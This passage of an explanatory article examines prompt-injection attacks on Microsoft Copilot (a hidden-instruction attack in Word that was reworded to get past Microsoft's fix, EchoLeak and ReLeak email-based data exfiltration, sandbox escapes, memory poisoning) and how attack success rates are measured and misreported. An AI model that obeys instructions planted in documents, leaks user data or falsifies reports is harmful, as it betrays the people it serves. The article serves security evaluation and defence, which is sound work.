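| 31 March | 25 | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| Early April | About 30 | Microsoft releases a new editing feature that blocks his wording. He rewords the instructions, the attack works again, and Microsoft opens a second case |
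| 14 July | 130 | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | 131 | The attack works with modified instructions on GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | 144 | Måløy publishes his findings. The attack still works |

Måløy waited 144 days to publish instead of the usual 90, including two extra weeks he offered after the second fix failed, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. When he published, The Hacker News searched two public vulnerability databases and Microsoft's update guide and found neither a CVE record nor a separate advisory.

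Most of these details come from Måløy, who withheld his exact wording, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. But Microsoft confirmed the original behaviour, which makes his account more credible. His test on 15 July used a newer model than GPT-5.5, which Microsoft had installed as a fix the day before. The test shows that the attack still worked on Copilot's newest model, but not that the same wording would have worked on GPT-5.5. Nobody has reported a real attack of this kind.

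### Fixing an instance and fixing a class

An instance fix blocks one way of carrying out an attack, while a class fix removes something that every attack of that kind needs. If an employee were downloading colleagues' payslips from the invented payroll program, blocking that employee's account would be an instance fix. Restoring the check that each payslip belongs to the person requesting it would be a class fix, because it would also stop anyone else from downloading colleagues' payslips.

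Microsoft's first repair to Copilot for Word was an instance fix, since it blocked Måløy's wording but not another version of the same instructions. Upgrading the model was a broader fix, because a better model might resist many wordings. But nobody can list every possible wording, so a vendor can't show by testing that a model resists them all. Måløy concluded that the two attempts "did not close the class", according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*.

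Måløy argues that detection can't solve the problem, because a model has to read a document to judge whether it is safe, and by then the document may already have influenced the judgement. A separate detector has the same weakness if it is also a language model, and it would need to be about as capable as the model it protects. This is a strong argument against relying on a detector alone, but it doesn't apply to restrictions that work without judging the text.

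Ravia gives an older example of such a restriction. In a stack overflow, a program writes too much data into part of its memory and overwrites whatever comes next, which may let an attacker take control. Programmers learned to place a known value, called a canary, where an overflow would change it, and to stop the program if the value had changed. This blocks most such attacks, including ones that use errors nobody has found yet.

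Something similar may be possible for assistants. If the software around the model stopped it from contacting any outside address once it had read a document from outside the company, EchoLeak would fail however the attacker worded the email. The assistant would also be less useful, since it couldn't read a supplier's offer and then look up the supplier's website. And the rule would not have stopped the attack on Word, where the damage was in the report itself. To stop that attack, the software might have to show the user every figure that differs from its source.

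Microsoft has endorsed part of this approach. In a post about AI memory quoted by The Hacker News, it wrote, "Prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary." It recommended using conventional software with fixed rules, rather than instructions to the model, to control access to stored memories.

### From EchoLeak to ReLeak

In December 2026 the researchers who had found EchoLeak published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. By then they worked for Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security. The table draws on Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* for their findings, and on other accounts of the two cases.

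| | EchoLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | December 2026 |
| Starting point | An email that Copilot reads | An email that Copilot reads |
| Ways of sending data out | An image address that passed through Microsoft Teams | An image address that Bing fetched; links in files that Copilot created; code in the sandbox |
| CVE identifiers | 1 | 3 |
| Time from report to fix | Nearly five months | Between 28 and 109 days |
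| Known victims | None | None |

The range for ReLeak follows from the dates in Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, which dates the reports to between 29 July and 20 August and the fixes to between 17 September and 15 November. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, the EchoLeak repair took longer partly because Microsoft's engineers found further vulnerabilities in May 2025, after a first fix was ready.

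Both attacks began with instructions in an outsider's email. Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one that the email presented as a routine business requirement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. Microsoft had blocked the route EchoLeak used to send data out, but the model still followed instructions in an outsider's email, so the researchers only needed to find another route.

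Varonis, a data-security firm, had already disclosed SearchLeak in June 2026, an attack that also sent data through Bing's image search but required the victim to click a link. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw. The first ReLeak attack, which Microsoft didn't fix until November, could still send data out through Bing.

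Researchers broke out of Copilot's code sandboxes at least three times that year. After Microsoft fixed the escape that Lahav found, the security firm PromptArmor reported a way round the network restrictions in Copilot Cowork, a version of the assistant that acts as an agent. Microsoft fixed that by 19 August. The third ReLeak attack got data out of a sandbox that, according to Microsoft's documentation, should have had no outside connection. Lahav had tried to reach outside addresses directly from Copilot's sandbox and failed. Either the sandbox changed between the two investigations or he missed a way out. Either way, a customer who relied on his negative result would have been wrong by the summer.

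Microsoft describes its defences as layered. Defender for Office 365, its email security product, inspects incoming mail, and classifiers look for injected instructions when Copilot reads a file or message. Microsoft acknowledges that these classifiers may not be available everywhere Copilot runs. Neither Microsoft nor Måløy has said whether either layer would detect the text he used in Word. In a post about attackers who manipulate an assistant's memory, Microsoft says that its protections keep changing and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

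Layers make an attack harder. EchoLeak had to get past four protections, and if any one of the first three had held, the data would not have left as it did. But the repair to a layer that failed may block only the method that defeated it. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and the number of successful attacks doesn't establish it. Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the company spent about three months taking Copilot apart to find EchoLeak. If ReLeak took longer with better tools, Copilot had become harder to attack, even though the attacks still succeeded.

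### What the CVE catalogue leaves out

Flaws in Copilot often get CVE records, but not consistently. A month before Måløy published the attack on Word, he disclosed a flaw that let a web page plant a false memory in Copilot. He also found that hidden instructions in email could make Copilot in Outlook misreport meeting times, put internal material into a reply to the attacker, or announce a cyberattack that wasn't happening. The Outlook flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-55145, but no one could find a CVE record for the attack on Word.

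Flaws in Word's assistant are eligible for CVE identifiers, so eligibility can't explain the difference. GCVE's *CVE-2026-21521* records an earlier flaw that disclosed information, and its tags show that the affected service runs only on the vendor's servers. The difference may be because the attack on Word falsified a document instead of leaking one, or because a CVE record usually describes a problem with a fix and this problem had none. The CVE Program's rules, however, call for an identifier whether or not a fix exists.

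The number of records also doesn't reliably match the number of weaknesses. The Copilot sandbox escape combined several errors under one identifier, and EchoLeak's main attack combined three vulnerabilities under one. ReLeak received three identifiers for three ways of exploiting the same failure to tell instructions from data. A buyer who judged severity by counting records would therefore rate ReLeak three times as bad as EchoLeak.

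Records can also arrive late. Microsoft fixed two of the ReLeak flaws on 11 and 15 November, but when Infosecurity Magazine reported on them in December, their CVE identifiers were still marked "reserved", with no public description. The CVE Program allows 72 hours to publish a record once its identifier becomes public, so Microsoft may still have been within the limit. But a customer watching the catalogue would not have learned of these flaws until weeks after the fix.

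### What changes without the customer doing anything

A company can usually say which version it tested of a payroll program it runs itself, but with a hosted assistant it may be testing a different system each month, because the vendor changes the assistant and employees keep adding data.

| What changes | Example | Effect on an earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Copilot for Word moved to GPT-5.5 in July 2026 | An attack that failed may now work, and the reverse |
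| Connected tools | Copilot gains the ability to search for source files by itself | The test didn't cover attacks that use the new tool |
| Permissions | A manager shares a salary folder with the whole company | The same successful attack now exposes more |
| Stored memory | A web page plants a false preference | A test on a new account doesn't apply to this user |
| Fixes on the vendor's servers | Microsoft closed EchoLeak for all customers at once | A failure found earlier may be out of date |

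New tools can change who is able to attack a system. In one of Måløy's tests, Copilot searched the user's online storage for a quarterly report, found the malicious document in a different folder and used it as a source. Because of that search, an attacker only needs to get the document into the user's files and make it look relevant, instead of having to persuade somebody to attach it. An earlier test with attached files would have missed this attack, and the customer might not have known when the search became available.

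An employee's permissions affect the damage an attack can do more than its chance of success. Suppose a test finds that an injected instruction works in 2% of attempts and that the employee can open 500 files. If colleagues then share another 20,000 files with everyone, the success rate stays at 2%, but each successful attack can reach 41 times as many files.

Assistants now keep information between conversations, which creates security risks. Varonis found a set of flaws called CoSnitch that let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The instructions survived a password change and a new login, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another attack that combined stored memory with a way to send data out, which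 Microsoft has since fixed.

Testers usually start with a clean account, so they can easily miss a problem that depends on something the assistant read weeks earlier. A fix that stops web pages from planting new memories may not delete the old ones. The false memory in Måløy's June finding stayed until the user removed it.

A fix on the vendor's servers closes the exposure window for all customers at once, without waiting for each to install a patch, but it is harder for customers to verify. A company that installs version 8.2 of a payroll program knows it has the fix. If its AI assistant resists an attack, however, it can't tell whether the vendor repaired something or the model happened to refuse.

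A server-side repair also doesn't always protect every customer. The fix for the Outlook flaw works only if the customer's administrators have switched on a setting that labels email from outside senders.

### Drift and evasion in classifiers

Classifiers can become less effective even if nobody changes them. Suppose a bank's fraud detector catches 95% of the kinds of fraud in its training data and 20% of a new kind. If the new kind grows to 40% of all fraud, the detector catches:

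0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20% = 65%

The fraud detector's code, settings and training data are the same as on the day it caught 95% of fraud, but the relationship between its inputs and the correct answers has changed. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift. It also affects honest customers. If many start paying by phone, the detector may block them because their payments don't look like those of earlier years.

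In practice, drift is hard to separate from deliberate evasion, since fraudsters often adopt new methods because the old ones no longer work. The two still need different tests, because a bank can measure drift by checking its detector against last month's confirmed frauds, but someone has to attack the detector to measure evasion.

Copilot's defence against injected instructions is a classifier. Ravia notes that training one takes many examples of real attacks, and that good collections are scarce. Such a classifier may catch the attacks in its training data but miss a malicious email that never mentions AI.

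### Why a random split flatters a malware detector

Developers commonly train a classifier on most of their examples, chosen at random, and test it on the rest. This works if future inputs resemble past ones, but it usually fails for malware, because malicious programs come in families that share code, and new families keep appearing.

Suppose a new malware family appears each month for two years, and a detector recognises 99% of the malware from families it has seen and 50% from families it hasn't. A random split puts samples from all 24 families in both the training and the test data, so the detector scores 99%. If the developers instead train it on the first year and test it on the new families of the second, it scores 50%. The random split gives the higher score because it trains the detector on second-year malware, which the developers wouldn't have had at the end of the first year.

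Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) examined this problem in *TESSERACT*. Published results for Android malware detectors looked almost perfect, with F1 scores as high as 0.99. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of malware that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They tested three detectors on about 129,000 apps from a three-year period, and found that the usual test methods had inflated earlier results. They proposed three rules for a realistic test:

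1. Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
2. The harmless and malicious apps in each part of the test must come from the same period. Otherwise, the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
3. The test data must contain a realistic share of malware.

The third rule matters because precision depends on how common malware is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless apps.

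| Share of malware in the test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 90% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 90.9% | 90% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90% | 0.62 |

The detector is the same in every row. A developer who tests it on equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps will report 0.94, but more than half of its alarms will be false at a company where one app in 100 is malicious.

Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a score that reflects how a detector ages. They measure its performance *f* in each of *N* periods after training and take the area under the resulting curve:

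AUT = [1 / (*N* − 1)] × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

If a detector's F1 scores in four successive months are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, its AUT is 0.70. A buyer who saw only the first month's score would expect 0.9. The AUT still doesn't show whether scores are rising or falling. A detector that scored 0.70 every month would have the same AUT and be a much safer choice for the fifth month.

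Later work confirmed that such detectors can lose accuracy quickly. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a detector on one year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They then had the system choose new apps for human analysts to label, and retrained it on those apps. Compared with the best earlier method of this kind, theirs reduced the share of malware missed from 14% to 9% and the share of harmless apps wrongly flagged from 0.86% to 0.48%. The improvement depends on analysts continuing to label new apps.

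Time-ordered testing corrects for drift but only partly for evasion. The malware in an old collection was written to get past the detectors of its day, by people who had never seen the detector being tested. The same is true of old prompt injections. Microsoft's first fix for Copilot in Word would have passed every test that used the text Måløy sent in March, but it failed within a week when he rewrote that text to get past it.

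## What an attack success rate means

An attack success rate is the share of attack trials that reach a stated goal under stated conditions. Four published prompt injection rates for Claude Opus 4.8 range from 0.5% to 7.03%, and all four can be correct because the conditions differ. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes 0.5% for one attempt on a general set of attacks and 5.5% for up to 15 attempts. VentureBeat reports 7.03% for single attempts in a coding environment by an attacker that adapts to the model, and 2.09% with extra safeguards switched on.

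### The choices inside the formula

If testers run *n* scenarios and allow up to *K* attempts in each, the usual definition is:

ASR = (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub>) / *n*

Each *s* is 1 if a judge accepts at least one attempt in that scenario as a success, and 0 otherwise. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use this formula for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer a request it should refuse. They point out that the resulting rate is a share of goals, not of responses. If an attacker makes 50 attempts in each of ten scenarios and breaks three of them, each on the last attempt, the rate is 30%, although only three of the 500 attempts (0.6%) worked.

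| Choice | Possible decisions | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Reading email, or browsing the web | Higher where attackers control more of what the agent reads |
| Attacker's goal | Sending a harmless email, or sending a security code | Often lower for goals that look suspicious or take many steps |
| System settings | With or without the vendor's filters | Filters can stop an attack that has fooled the model |
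| Attempts | One, or a hundred | More attempts can only raise it, if one success is enough |
| Judge | A list of keywords, a program that checks the outcome, another AI model, or a person | Judges can disagree widely about the same responses |
| Averaging | Counting a scenario if any attempt works, or only if all do | Much higher for "any" than for "all" |

*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes the stricter "all" rule as a measure of how dependable an attack is. If an attack works half the time and testers try it ten times in each scenario, its success rate is 99.9% under the "any" rule and 0.1% under the "all" rule. The "any" rule is more relevant to a company worried about its mail, because a thief needs only one successful attempt to steal a file.

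### One trial, from request to score

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of office-like tasks for testing prompt injection against agents. It simulates a workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each user task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases.

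In one workspace case, the user wants a summary of the day's appointments and the attacker wants a security code from the user's inbox. The trial runs as follows:

1. The test software fills an invented inbox, calendar and file store, and plants the attacker's instruction in text that the agent will read, such as a calendar entry.
2. The agent receives the user's request and a list of tools, and looks up the appointments. The planted instruction comes back with them.
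3. The agent either ignores the instruction and writes the summary, or searches the inbox for the code and emails it to the attacker.
4. One program checks whether the agent completed the user's task. Another checks whether the code went to the attacker's address.

The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues checked this with ordinary programs rather than an AI judge, because an instruction that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

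Checks of this kind are repeatable, but they can miss partial successes. One goal in the travel environment was both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email the user's personal details to the attacker. OpenAI's GPT-4o often did one but not the other, so the attack scored 0%, even though the booking alone could leave the user with a hotel bill.

### Why an agent that does nothing scores well

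An agent that refuses every request or can't operate its tools has an attack success rate of 0%. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that the more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting the instruction.

AgentDojo therefore also measures usefulness. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without any of the attacker's side effects. An attack that only confuses the agent lowers utility under attack without counting as a success for the attacker. Most of the models lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility this way.

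The extra measures distinguish defences that have similar attack success rates. A program that scanned incoming text for injections cut the rate to 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Another defence had the model choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted text, and withheld the rest, so an agent asked to summarise mail could not send any. This defence cut the rate to 7.5% without blocking harmless text, but it can't help in the 17% of cases where the user's task needs the same tools as the attack.

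### What a hundred attempts reveal

If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. But the single-attempt rate would also be 1% if attacks always worked in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest.

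| System | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 1% chance in every scenario | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Attacks always work in 1% of scenarios and never in the others | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If a vendor publishes only the single-attempt figure, readers can't tell which of the two systems it describes. Limiting how many attempts an outsider gets would help the system in the first row but would do nothing for the one in the second, where the vendor has to fix the scenarios in which the attack always succeeds.

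Real systems fall in between. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released in January 2025, describes tests on an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff tried to make it pursue five goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others.

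The average also gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand. When CAISI separated the results by goal, it found a high success rate for running a malicious program, one of the most dangerous goals. Two agents with the same average could pose very different risks if successful attacks mostly made one send harmless emails and the other run malicious programs.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates against the model for three different numbers of attempts, from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The table compares these rates with two calculations.

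| Attempts | Reported | If every scenario were equally vulnerable | If vulnerability varied between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 28% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 65% |

The last column assumes that the chance of success follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses this distribution for requests that differ in difficulty. With its two parameters written as *a* and *b*, the chance that *K* attempts all fail is:

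[*b* / (*a* + *b*)] × [(*b* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1)] × … × [(*b* + *K* − 1) / (*a* + *b* + *K* − 1)]

The column uses *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 8.1, which make the chance small in most scenarios and substantial in a few. The fit is rough, but at 100 attempts it is far closer than assuming that all scenarios are equally vulnerable. A buyer who made that assumption and applied the 4.7% rate to each attempt would expect an attack to succeed in almost every scenario.

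*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a paper on extracting data from language models, proves a more general limit for a single scenario. If the best possible single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, no strategy of *n* attempts can succeed with probability greater than 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, even if the attacker learns from each failure. Testers, however, know only the best attempt they have found so far, and stronger attackers may find a better one.

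Repeating an attack is informative only if the outcome can vary. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that sent one fixed text to a model 100 times, at a setting meant to produce the same answer each time, so the 100 attempts gave little more information than one. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. A result near 1 shows that the attempts differed. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) deliberately used such a setting to run 13 models on AgentDojo, which makes results easier to reproduce but gives little information about repeated attempts.

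Even two success rates from the same study may count attempts differently. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) report that attacks on GPT-5 succeeded about 5% of the time on average, and that at least one of four attempts succeeded in 30% of cases. But four attempts that average 5% can succeed in at most 20% of cases, even if every success is in a different case, so the two figures must come from different sets of runs.

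### How developers report attempts in 2026

Developers publish many of these rates in system cards, which describe a model's tests at release. VentureBeat reports that the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, separates results by environment, number of attempts and safeguards. Schneier on Security quotes the later general benchmark from the Claude Opus 5 card.

| Model | Test | 1 attempt | Repeated attempts |
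|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% over 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Not quoted | 57.1% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | General benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark | General benchmark | Not quoted | 16.5% within 15 |
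| GPT-5.6 Sol | General benchmark | Not quoted | 20.0% within 15 |

If each attempt on Claude Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The reported 2.0% is fairly close, so the model's remaining weakness seems to be spread over many cases instead of concentrated in a few where attacks always succeed. Extra attempts therefore still help an attacker.

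These cards are much more informative than a single percentage, but the rates in different rows aren't directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% in coding, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 had 7.03%. The newer model probably faced different attacks, rather than being much easier to fool. The general benchmark has also changed. According to TechFeed, the current one replaced a benchmark on which Claude models already had nearly perfect scores.

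Results also depend on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when the attacker writes to the model directly, but higher ones when the attack arrives through tools or outside content. The second result is more relevant to a company whose assistant reads suppliers' email.

The denominator can also be easy to misread. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that, with its improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks the model encountered succeeded. That is not a percentage of the environments, so it doesn't mean that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 1.4% chance of getting in.

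### A thousand runs of a hundred prompts

A success rate measured in a small test can be far from the true rate. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a browser had a success rate of 0% across 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, if the scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will face.

For rates that aren't zero, a common choice is the Wilson interval. With an observed rate *r* in *n* independent trials, the 95% limits are:

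[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

One success in 43 trials is a rate of 2.3%, but the interval runs from 0.4% to 12.1%.

The formula needs independent trials, and testers often count repeated runs as if they were independent. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) ran 100 attack prompts ten times each and reported rates out of 1,000 runs. If a prompt that works once nearly always works again, the ten runs contain little more information than one. When *m* scenarios have *k* runs each, the number of independent runs they are worth is about:

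*m* *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*c*]

Here *c* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. The 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 182 independent runs if *c* is 0.5, and to 100 if *c* is 1.

The number of independent runs can change the conclusion. For one model, adding a formatting change to the prompts raised the success rate from 9.8% to 13.5%. With 1,000 independent runs each with and without the change, the margin of error on that difference would be about 2.8 percentage points, so the change would appear to have an effect. With only 100 each, the margin would be about 9 points, too wide to tell. Comparing each prompt with its own altered version could recover some precision, because the same 100 prompts are used with and without the change.

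The problem remains even without repeated runs. AgentDojo's 629 cases reuse 97 user tasks and 27 goals, and TechFeed reports that the 1,130 attacks in the newer general benchmark cover only 28 scenarios. The simplest correction is to average the attempts within each scenario, then calculate the uncertainty from the differences between scenarios. If testers saved the individual results, this takes almost no extra work, although the wider intervals make the results less impressive.

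### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support their conclusions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A success rate is an estimate of something wider than the test, namely the chance that a certain kind of attacker reaches a certain kind of goal.
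2. Comparing two estimates makes sense only if they estimate comparable quantities. Nobody would rank two medical treatments by comparing two-year survival under one with three-year survival under the other.
3. Each test must also measure its own quantity accurately.
4. Many published comparisons fail one or both of these conditions.

In a study of jailbreaks, Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. Their method collected 392 responses to each request and counted the best one, while the rival method got only one response. A method with a 1% chance of success per response would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent responses, so the gap doesn't show which method is better.

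Chouldechova and colleagues then tested simple repetition, sending 160 supposedly harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta. Chu and colleagues had earlier found a success rate of 31% with one response to each of these requests. With 50 responses to each, at a setting that makes answers more varied, the rate was 83%. The most successful jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different judge. A sophisticated attack should therefore outperform plain repetition before anyone credits its success to its design.

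Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that a model clearly couldn't answer without breaking OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would look unsafe mainly because the test counted borderline and acceptable requests as harmful.

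Their case is strongest against comparisons between studies with different rules, and weaker against a single test that gives every model the same attacks, the same number of attempts and a reliable judge. The gap between 2.0% and 20.0% on the general benchmark therefore deserves more weight than a gap between two vendors' separate tests. They also exempt testing that only looks for examples of failure, since one working attack is useful to know about whatever its success rate. Because their evidence comes from selected studies, it doesn't show what share of all comparisons is unsound.

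### The judge's mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on three open models with 50 requests each, and scored the results with different judges. One attack translated the requests into languages that were rare in the models' training data. Its success rate was the highest of the eight, 96.0%, when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success. When an AI judge scored responses on whether they were specific and convincing, its rate was the lowest of the eight, 2.7%.

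They then read 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. A keyword search counts that as a success because the model didn't refuse. The low figure is probably closer to the truth here, but Nguyen and colleagues had no independent set of correct labels, so they couldn't calculate either judge's error rate.

Even an equally accurate judge can make two equally secure systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected rate as:

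expected ASR = *T* × *q* + *F* × (1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the true success rate, *T* is the share of real successes the judge recognises, and *F* is the share of failures it counts as successes. They give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The error rates below follow from their figures.

| | *T* | *F* | True rate | Expected measured rate |
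|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 50% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

If testers know both error rates, they can work backwards:

*q* = (measured rate − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

This gives 50% for both systems. The correction works, but it requires people to label a sample of responses from each system, because the error rates from one system may not apply to another.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.2% and the judge catches every success but wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks, the measured rate will be about 1.2%, six times the true rate. Repeated attempts make this worse. Against a system that resists every attack, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

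### Attacks that never arrived

A test can also go wrong before anything reaches the judge. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) examined a prompt injection test and its harness, the software that ran it. In 39 of the 43 attack scenarios, the harness never placed the attacker's text where the agent would read it. The harness reported no error and counted each of these scenarios as an attack trial.

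The harness also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's own task required the same tool. Suppose a user asks for a database report and the attacker wants the agent to copy bank details from the same database. An agent that wrote the report and ignored the attacker would count as compromised. Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by checking what the agent had done with the tool. The success rate fell from 21.7% (56 runs) to 1.2% (three runs).

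The attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 62.8% to 0% in the corrected harness. The model reached the planted text in 41 of 43 scenarios, so the harness had delivered the attacks this time. But 0 successes in 43 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.2%, and Shaw warns that the result doesn't show that the model is safe, because nobody had adapted the attacks to it. Another model couldn't operate its tools at all, so Shaw classed its security as unmeasurable rather than secure.

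Shaw is one independent researcher who examined one test, so these error rates may not be typical. But the mistakes are easy to make, and CAISI's staff also had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios before using them.

The corrected harness will not start unless the planted text is somewhere the agent will read and the success condition refers to tools and data that exist. These checks would have caught the missing attacks before any run. The harness also saves every tool call, so others can check the score. But somebody has to create a separate set of mail, files and data for every scenario and state exactly what would count as success. A condition that is too narrow could miss an attack that reaches the same goal by another route.

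### Splitting the rate by where the attack stopped

An attack can fail because the model ignores the instruction or because other software blocks the resulting action. *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) sorts trials into four outcomes, using a scheme from earlier work. The invented figures below show how two systems with the same success rate can differ.

| Outcome of 100 attacks | System A | System B |
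|---|---|---|
| Refusal: the model doesn't follow the instruction | 97 | 60 |
| Partial delivery: the attack gets part of the way | 1 | 3 |
| Interception: software around the model blocks the action | 0 | 35 |
| Penetration: the attacker reaches the goal | 2 | 2 |

Han calls the total of the last three outcomes the semantic breach rate. It is 3% for System A and 40% for System B. If an update accidentally switched off the blocking software, System B's penetration rate could rise to 37%, while System A's would stay the same.

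In Anthropic's browser test, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model on its own and 1.4% with the improved safeguards, so the safeguards stopped most of the attacks that worked against the model alone. A customer who uses the same model in other software may not have those safeguards.

A low penetration rate can also hide partial damage. In Han's tests of malicious tools, warning labels sharply reduced penetration when the agent needed the tool for its work, but 76.1% of those trials still leaked data locally. Splitting the rate shows these failures if testers have a record of what each layer did. For a hosted assistant, usually only the vendor has that record.

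### What a more reliable rate costs

Running each of AgentDojo's 629 cases 25 times would take 15,725 runs for every model and every defence. Testers can reduce this by repeating only a random sample of cases, but the estimate will be less precise.

Human judging takes more time. Illendula and colleagues read all 1,200 transcripts from their second experiment to decide whether each attack had succeeded. If each transcript took five minutes, the reading would have taken 100 hours. A program that checks the outcome takes much less time per run, but somebody has to write and test it first.

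Differences between low success rates take the most data to detect. Shaw calculates that a test needs 62 attack scenarios per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 35%. By the same method, detecting a drop from 0.5% to 0.2% would take about 6,100 independent scenarios for each system, and repeating the same 28 scenarios would not add independent ones.

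## How the strength of the attacker changes the result

Meta-SecAlign-70B is a language model trained to resist prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-like tasks, a standard attack text succeeded against it in 5% of cases, while an automated attacker that could revise its text up to 800 times succeeded in 96%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures for the same model, so the difference comes from the attacker. A buyer who saw only the 5% figure would overestimate the model's resistance to prompt injection.

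### Five ways to look for an attack

Testing in which people or programs play the attacker is known as red teaming. The table lists five methods, roughly in order of effort.

| Method | What it costs | What it finds | What a result of zero supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attacks | One run per attack, once somebody has compiled the list | Known attacks that still work | The system resists those texts |
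| Automated search | From dozens to hundreds of thousands of queries per scenario | New wordings | This program fails within its budget |
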